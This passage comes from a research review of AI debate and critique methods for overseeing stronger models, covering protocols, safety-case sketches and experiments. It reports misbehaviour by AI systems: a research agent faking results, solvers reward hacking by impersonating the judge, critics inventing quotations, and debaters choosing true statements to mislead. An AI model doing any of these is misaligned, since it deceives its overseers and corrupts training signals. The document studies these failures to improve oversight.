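Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a first repair in 2023, called doubly-efficient debate. The first debater must write out its entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Its opponent goes through all the steps and points to a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step. If the case for the dam has 10,000 steps, the engineer examines only a handful because the opponent has gone through them all. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

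Obfuscation fails here because every step of the argument is written out. The opponent can find the bad step by going through the list and predicting how a person would judge each one. The same researchers also handled a problem that the 2018 paper had left open. When a process involves chance, a dishonest debater can pick random events that are each plausible but together produce an absurd outcome. Under the new rules, both debaters contribute to every random number, so neither can choose it.

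The later paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge has to read. For a computation made up of 2²⁰ (about a million) logic gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no values into one, the judge needs to read only 23 bits of the debate: 20 to learn which gate the opponent disputes and three to check it. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not address obfuscation.

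Debate was originally meant to let a short exchange replace an argument too long to write down, and doubly-efficient debate gives up much of that hope. Under it, a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If a system predicts that the rock is weak because it has learned from thousands of similar cases, it may have no step-by-step argument to write.

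### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. It is meant to keep the exchange short but changes who has to find the error. One system, the prover, argues for an answer, and a second, the estimator, never has to attack the argument.

1. The estimator says how likely the answer is to be right. The prover receives a small reward that depends on how far this estimate agrees with its own answer.
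2. The prover splits the question into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for them.
4. The prover chooses a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover splits that sub-claim in turn, and the estimator gives new probabilities. The prover gains if they differ from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses if they differ in the other.
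6. This continues until the last round, where human judgement replaces the estimator's numbers. The possible rewards grow from round to round, so the last one counts most.

In the false argument for the dam, the estimator can say that exactly one of the 100 sub-claims is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true, which implies that the conclusion is false. To win, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, but it doesn't know which sub-claim is false either. If it picks one at random, it almost always picks a true one, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point and correcting it earns almost nothing. The new rules therefore shift the disadvantage of not knowing where the error is from the honest critic to the prover.

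*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that the estimator can find probabilities for the sub-claims that the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The estimator does not need to determine which sub-claims are true, and it needs only a limited amount of computation beyond the prover's own. That limit depends on splitting claims into only a few parts at a time, because the bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q for q sub-claims. With 100 sub-claims at once, this factor is 2³⁰⁰, so in practice the prover would have to arrange them in layers.

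An honest prover can win only if its argument meets further conditions, which Irving lists in an online comment as stability, compactness and provability.

An argument is stable if no small error can overturn its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε. Suppose the question is whether most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds do. Reversing the answer would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For the 100 sub-claims about the dam, ρ is 100, because an error in any one of them is enough to overturn the conclusion.

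Provability means that the prover knows the correct answers to the sub-claims as well as to the original question. Irving explains that this is necessary because some mathematical ways of rewriting a problem always produce enough independent evidence for stability, so without provability the stability condition would exclude very little. Compactness probably refers to limits on the size of the argument, such as splitting claims into only a few parts at a time.

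The estimator can still defeat an unstable argument that is false, so the protocol remains safe, but it also defeats true ones. Suppose the dam is safe and the argument for its safety depends on all 100 sub-claims. The estimator can again say that one of them is false, and the honest prover can show only that each probability is off by one percentage point.

Even stable arguments may give a weak training signal. The payoff guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, while the final round can change the score by as much as 1. The guarantee against false arguments also holds only on average over many questions, so it can fail on some individual questions.

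An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### The limit on fragile arguments

The same three researchers worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover splits its claim into sub-claims and states which are true. The opponent then calculates, from the structure of the argument alone, how easily an error could overturn it. If the argument is more fragile than the rules allow, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on how much each one matters, and the process repeats until it reaches a single claim that the judge checks.

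One example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. If the prover says that two thirds do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers it counted as favourable must be wrong or misdescribed. Checking one of the counted papers at random then catches the lie with probability at least 1/4. If the prover says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one mistake would reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

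The probabilities multiply across levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 3,000 debates would catch it 95% of the time. That is a lot of debates for one question, but far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a full tree with 99 sub-claims at each split.

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee applies to each question separately. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas the estimator's winning strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on the particular prover it faces. Finally, the new opponent needs information only about how the argument fits together, not about which sub-claims are false.

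Li and colleagues also proved a limit in 2026. If asking a person is the only way to learn how they would judge a claim, settling an argument of depth d takes at least about ρ to the power d judgements, even if the opponent is honest and can see the whole tree. For 100 sub-claims that must all be true, this means checking on the order of 100 of them. Barnes and Christiano had suspected as much in 2020, when they wrote that one could trust only arguments small enough, or robust enough, for random searching to find the flaws.

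The theorem still leaves room for progress. An opponent may be able to find errors using its own knowledge, without asking anyone, and human judgement may have regularities that a protocol could exploit. Li and colleagues rule out neither, though they think it implausible that the classical mathematical methods for exploiting such regularities could carry over to people.

How limiting this is depends on the subject. Arguments that weigh many pieces of evidence, as in medicine or law, are often stable. Contracts and computer programs are less stable, because one wrong character can matter. The case for the dam lies somewhere in between. It may be stable enough if it comes down to three necessary conditions, each supported by several independent measurements. If it depends on a hundred calculations that must all be right, current theory offers no shortcut, and the developer has to check most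 of them or find a different argument.

### True statements, chosen for effect

All these protocols aim to make the verdict correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers what else the judge takes away from the exchange. There are usually many honest ways to win a debate, and a system can choose among them to serve other goals. Suppose the dam really is unsafe, and several true objections would prove it. A debater could lead the engineer to distrust a particular contractor by raising only the objections that make that contractor look bad. The engineer would reach the right verdict on the dam but would also come away with a one-sided view of the contractor, who was not the subject of the debate.

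Holland and colleagues' formal example uses the version of doubly-efficient debate for processes that involve chance. At each step the first debater reports a probability, and the judge rejects the report only if it misses by more than a set tolerance. The debater can therefore shade every report slightly in one direction and still win. Holland and colleagues measure how much the debate, as the judge sees it, then reveals about a second, hidden question. This amount grows with the square of the bias and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate can reveal a good deal through errors each too small for the judge to reject.

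They suggest having the opponent also look for errors that persist in the same direction over a stretch of rounds. This limits the debater's freedom but gives the judge more work, and it addresses only this strategy. The result is purely theoretical. It measures the information available to the judge and does not show that anyone would be misled by it. Still, none of the repairs to obfuscated arguments addresses this problem, because it can arise even when every statement in the debate is acceptable and the verdict is right.

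### What a developer could claim

Even a working protocol would be only one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to set out the rest in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

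The proposed setting limits the damage. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which it sends back a report and the developers reset the data centre. They would not ask either copy about matters that turn on value judgements. The developer would then have to defend four claims:

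1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this way gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction from rising too far.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

If all four hold, debate limits how often the agent misbehaves. This is useful where many small mistakes are tolerable, but much less so where a single wrong answer could be catastrophic.

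Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind in 2025, and they named three missing pieces. The first is evidence that the model is not avoiding certain winning arguments during training so that they are never reinforced. It might do this, for instance, to keep something hidden from people. The researchers said that they did not know how to get this evidence. One of their early ideas is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward does not fall much, it was probably not avoiding winning arguments.

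The second piece was a protocol that withstands obfuscated arguments. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. Later work has strengthened this part of the sketch the most, but only for stable arguments. If an argument is unstable, the protocol returns no useful answer, so a research agent whose questions mostly need unstable arguments would be safe but not very helpful.

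The third is good human input. People, or models that imitate them, must reliably reward correct answers to the simple questions at the bottom of a debate. The theorems take these judgements as their standard of truth, so only experiments can show whether real judges are that reliable.

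## Does debate help a weaker judge in experiments?

Researchers have tested debate on several kinds of judge since 2018, and the results vary. Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters could read something the judge could not. When the judge could see everything, the outcome depended on who was judging and on what the experimenters compared debate with. In 2026 several groups trained capable models through debate. In the best of those runs, a model took much longer to start fooling its judge than under ordinary AI feedback, though only on mathematics problems whose answers the researchers already knew.

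### Debating over a hidden text

In the image game that Irving and colleagues built in 2018, the debating programs saw the whole image and the judge saw only six pixels. Later experiments often kept this arrangement but replaced the image with a long text. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about passages of several thousand words. A careful reader can answer the questions, so the experimenters know which side is right, and they can keep the judge less informed than the debaters by withholding the passage.

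The first tests with people found no benefit. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a passage to write one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage did no better with both arguments than without them. A follow-up in which each side also replied to the other found no benefit either. A few extracts from the passage, chosen by people who had read it, did help the judges.

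*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with longer exchanges and skilled human debaters. The human judges could see only short quotations from the passage, chosen by the debaters. As a baseline, the paper introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time and the judge can ask questions. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy.

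Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stronger language models as debaters and did find a benefit. Weaker models judged the debates without seeing the passage that the questions were about. They were right 48% of the time without a debate and 76% after one, while human judges went from 60% to 88%. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one a judge model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate, including judges whose preferences weren't used to select the arguments. Human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies.

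That was the most encouraging result of the early period, because the 2018 proposal depends on the pressure to win pushing debaters towards the truth. But much of the gain depends on the judge not seeing the passage. On a question with two options, a judge without the passage can do little better than guess, so any genuine quotation is a large improvement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than checking it better. In the dam example, the judge in these experiments is like an engineer who has never received the drilling logs, and debate gets her the right page. The experiments are weaker evidence that debate would help an engineer who has every log and still cannot tell whether the rock is strong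 enough.

### What consultancy measures

Debate usually beat consultancy in these experiments, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Suppose a model can correctly answer 90% of the questions and acts as a consultant to a judge who accepts whatever answer it argues for. If the experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant may argue for its own answer, the judge is right 90% of the time, even though he is no better at judging. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed this second version in 2024 under the name open consultancy.

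The assigned version still measures how easily a persuasive system can mislead a person. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* found that judges agreed with consultants more often as the consultants got stronger, which made the verdicts worse, as *Confirmation bias* explains. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many errors in the 2023 human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. They also observe that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. How worrying this is depends on how often a model would argue for something false without being told to, and developers can't measure that directly on questions they can't check.

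In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model on debates against itself, using QuALITY questions with two options. As the model got better at winning, the judge's verdicts became more accurate. Training consultants to persuade the judge showed no such trend. They also tested "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer from consultants who cannot see each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single consultant, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. However, training better consultants did not make the judge more accurate under double consultancy, which a method needs if it is to keep working as models improve.

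Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the experiments on debate do not generalise to other oversight methods. To replace this mix of baselines, they propose comparing all methods by the agent score difference, which measures how much better an agent scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. The lazy judge produces a difference of zero however often the experimenters make the consultant lie, because he rewards truth and falsehood equally. This measure is closer to what matters in training, where the reward has to favour honest answers. The later experiments described below still report judge accuracy, solver accuracy or variants of these, so it remains hard to compare debate with other methods on one scale.

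### Judges who can see the whole problem

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate on a much broader set of tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images as well as reading. Weaker language models judged stronger ones, and on most tasks the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone on reading questions where the judge couldn't see the text, but results on other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in the earlier studies.

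The researchers also let one debater, or the consultant, choose which answer to argue for. Judges again accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, so debate's advantage does not come entirely from assigning models to argue for wrong answers. The researchers remained optimistic about debate partly because they had tested only off-the-shelf models. A judge who gains little from one debate might still provide a better training reward over many thousands of debates.

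Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much weaker than the debaters the judge can be. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 10 out of 11. They tested four games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it: debate (with the judge as overseer), the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors hidden in code, and a wargame. In the debates, which used questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did no better against the judge.

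The researchers used these results to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each one supervised a somewhat stronger system. Across a gap of 400 points, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the wargame. The rates were lower when the system at the top was stronger. Debate's lead may be partly due to its format, since a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. The calculation also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, which two copies of one model might not do.

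### A critic as a second opinion

Elasky and colleagues addressed both complaints about the early experiments. Their judges see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model has to argue for a position it considers false. One model solves a problem and defends its solution, and a critic reads the solution and decides for itself whether to agree. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct, and that verdict could serve as a reward in training. This setup is closer to asking for a second opinion than to the contest that Irving and colleagues had in mind. The baseline is open consultancy, which has the same solver but no critic.

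The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with equal weight on recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table gives the percentage-point gain in that score from adding a critic. Its last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, first for consultancy and then for debate.

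| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge's own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
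| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The first fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the gain came mostly from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. This is the more useful correction in training, because a model rewarded for bad answers learns to produce more of them. On the programming problems, giving the judge a second independent consultant cost about as much as adding a critic but did not produce the same gain.

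A judge that solved only 12.5% of the problems gained 14 points, while one that solved 59% gained almost nothing, so raw ability does not predict which judges benefit. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection. The gpt-oss judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version of the work, adds mathematics problems and instead describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. Five pairings of models are too few to choose between these explanations, and the two tasks also differ in difficulty. The researchers acknowledge these limits for their original explanation.

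Rebuttals did not improve the judge's performance, since a judge who saw only the critic's first message did as well as one who read the full exchange. The two agreed on at least 94% of verdicts in the pairings where debate helped. A single critique may therefore be enough for labelling answers. But debate theory relies on many rounds to narrow a large disagreement to a small one, and this experiment did not require that.

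### Training through debate

A critic that helps with one verdict might fail once a model has trained against the judge for thousands of steps. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated that pressure without training the model. For each question, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, acting as the judge, then scored every combination. Picking the solutions that scored best shows roughly where training would lead. On programming problems, the solutions that the judge scored highest without a critique were worse than average. Adding a critic reversed this, and accuracy rose.

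Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, so an ordinary critique was enough. Debate's designers expected competition to improve both sides, and this result neither supports that idea nor does much to refute it. The main analysis covered 28 questions, at about $500 each, and the group says its method could not have detected a small effect. The group also had to turn off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding the real one, and by then the judge no longer trusted them.

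In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, and a fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assessed whether its answers were right. In the comparison run, the judge read only the solution. In the debate run, a second copy of the solver, trained at the same time, first wrote a short critique. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers kept the answer key out of training and used it only for measurement.

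Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and sometimes by declaring a problem flawed. Impersonation appeared about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key.

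The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, which matters more. The other run collapsed, and on a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop it before that happened. Debate also still worked when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to under 50 words. Adding a turn in which the solver answered the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with one critique.

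The critic's behaviour was less reassuring than these numbers. In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training, and they prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but after training it nitpicked them anyway, because it was rewarded for doing so. Facing the weakened judge, it invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. The researchers also trained a critic to persuade the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. It learned slowly, although a similar critic that only had to give the verdict itself learned well.

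These results conflict with others from the same year. Wells and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Kenton and colleagues describe as similar, also found that debate training made a model better at mathematics, but their critic learned to win with baseless objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning artificially. Kenton and colleagues also disagree with Arcadia Alignment about whether the critic must learn alongside the solver. In their early runs, a critic that did not was no better than having no critic, but Arcadia Alignment found such a critic sufficient. The two groups used different tasks, and selecting among finished answers applies much weaker pressure than training, so both could be right about their own setting.

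Prover-estimator debate, the theorists' main answer to obfuscated arguments, has had a much weaker test. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY questions and report that the system settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. They conclude that incentives that are good in theory need not lead a trained model to the intended behaviour. That may well be true, but both players started from a one-billion-parameter model that sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a capable model would learn.

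### People who start out wrong

Most of this later work uses language models as judges. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study began with no view on the question, which left open how debate affects people who already hold one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this with 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy could quote from a text that the judge could not see.

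After reading one debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues take this as support for using debate to help people supervise AI systems. But the debate judges began below 50%, so random guessing would also have improved their score. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The consultancy judges also began ten points higher, which makes the two changes hard to compare.

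The researchers also asked some judges about a different claim on the same topic, to see whether a corrected belief carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the statistical test doesn't support that. Groups did better than individuals. When several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

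Language models gained much less as judges. In one setting GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and most other settings showed no comparable gain. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 such experiments, so a few would look significant by chance. Models that start at 85% also have less to gain from a debate than people who start at 41%. Still, the results fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that some judge models were shown a critic's objection and did not use it. Adding more judge models did not help either. On panels of copies of one model, correct minorities switched to the wrong answer more often than incorrect minorities switched to the right one, even when the correct minority was more confident. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

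If developers used debate in training, AI judges would give most of the verdicts, and their response to debate varies between models. A developer would therefore have to test its own judge on questions with known answers and hope that the result holds for questions without them.

### Beyond the answer key

Most of the answer keys in these experiments were easy to obtain. Any patient reader could supply the answers for QuALITY, and a test program could supply them for code.

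Researchers at New York University tried to test a much wider gap in ability, meant to resemble the one between human experts and a far superior system. They asked people with no programming experience to read arguments from language models and then say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that they dropped the project in that form after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy questions. Without competent arguments for wrong answers, the experiment could not test whether debate helps judges catch a dishonest debater.

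Kenton and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they instructed their solver to give wrong answers. At first it sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win. They call this a mild test and leave models that have learned to deceive for future work. A model with its own reason to hide an error might not stop trying so easily.

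The debates were also short and mostly free-form, with little of the structure that theorists have added since 2020. Few gave a dishonest debater room to build an obfuscated argument. Michael and colleagues warned that on some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge to follow, which would end in a stalemate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the weaknesses of that format.

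Few experiments have tested debate on open-ended work. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) compared three AI reports on each of 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and two came from tools in which several models debate. The researchers who wrote each meta-analysis ranked the reports without knowing which system had produced them. Havranek and Irsova had built the debate tools and expected them to win, but they concluded that debate probably did not help. No weak judge picked a winner, so the study doesn't test the 2018 proposal, but it is one of the few that measure success by experts' opinions of real work.

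No experiment has tested a human judge with a system that knows more than any expert, on a question nobody can yet settle. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and solver are similar models with similar training, and that people supervising a far superior system may fail in ways they can't observe in their experiment. Researchers could come closer to this situation by using questions whose answers arrive later, such as the outcome of an experiment still under way, and scoring the judges when the result comes in. The experimenters then wouldn't know the answers during the debate, though they could still test only questions that somebody eventually answers.

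## Does AI assistance help people find errors?

In the first step of recursive reward modelling, the third of the 2018 proposals, one trained model helps a person evaluate another model's work. Researchers have studied this step in some detail since 2022, mostly with critique models, which point out flaws in an answer so that a person can judge it better. People usually find more errors with this help than without it. However, the benefit disappeared on very hard programming problems and among practised reviewers, and some ways of presenting the help made people do worse. Hardly anyone has tried the recursive part of the proposal, in which models trained this way help people evaluate later models.

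### Sandwiching

To test whether AI assistance improves people's judgments, an experimenter needs someone who knows the right answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, suggested choosing tasks on which a model outperforms ordinary people but not experts, a design she called sandwiching. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method except asking an expert, and the experts check the result at the end.

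Bowman and colleagues repeat Ajeya Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model's training text contains far more medical research than any doctor has read, but also a great deal of outdated research and bad advice from social media. The question is whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice. If they could do this on the first attempt, without correction from doctors, and a similar method worked on many other tasks, experts would have some reason to think they could supervise a model that outperforms them.

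Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Ten people took part, five on each of two tasks. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that runs from school subjects to professional ones. The other had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the roughly 5,000-word story it was based on. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters that often made mistakes.

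| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone on both tasks. They did this by cross-examining it. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation each time, so that the model's earlier answers could not influence the next one. On the reading task, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

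The sample was tiny, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant on each task. These two didn't fit the design because they scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, but excluding them also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The interface showed the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer would have, although accuracy improved by less than a percentage point between the first and second halves of the work.

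Participants also became too confident. With the model's help, average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and the participants did not know enough to check them.

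Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that evaluating an answer may be no easier than producing it when the answer is just "yes" or "no". Evaluation becomes easier than production if the answer comes with an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. The participants had to get explanations by questioning the model, whereas a critique model supplies them.

### Critiques of summaries

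Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a story was summarised as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The same model learned both tasks from human-written examples, so the critic was as capable as the writer.

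In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor. The largest group were omissions, which sentence-by-sentence checking misses.

A longer list of flaws could contain more false ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some labellers write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without AI help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged a similar share of the critiques valid, 73% without help and 71% with it. This is good evidence that AI help improved people's judgement, though they still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

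The researchers also compared how well their models told good answers from flawed ones with how well they described the flaws. Larger models were better at both, but there was no clear sign that their ability to describe flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. In the dam example, a model might give the report a low score without being able to point to page 212. The engineer would then have a warning but no way to check it, much like the judge facing an obfuscated argument.

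### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI tried critiques on more realistic work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise Python code written by ChatGPT. Training a critic on human feedback raises the original problem again, because people have to judge whether the critiques are right.

McAleese and colleagues planted errors in code to make critiques easier to judge. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had found it. Critics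 trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors often disagreed about which critique of such code was better. The training therefore worked best when a person already knew the error, which is impossible for errors that no person can find.

The human reviewers in the comparison were experienced contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own bugs, which a person had already spotted once, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft beat reviewers working alone in about 60% of comparisons, a modest gain over the 50% expected if the help made no difference.

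CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". They could adjust the length of the critiques, but critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs and also reported more false ones, and they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and less often added any. With its help, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was to filter the model's claims.

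These results measure the quality of critiques. McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques lead to better verdicts, using hard competition problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution but gave the critic only one attempt at each. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved verdicts on similar problems with one pairing of models, but the judge was also a model.

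In one test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much the critic helps, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and some reviewers may have believed an incorrect critique.

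### Evidence without a verdict

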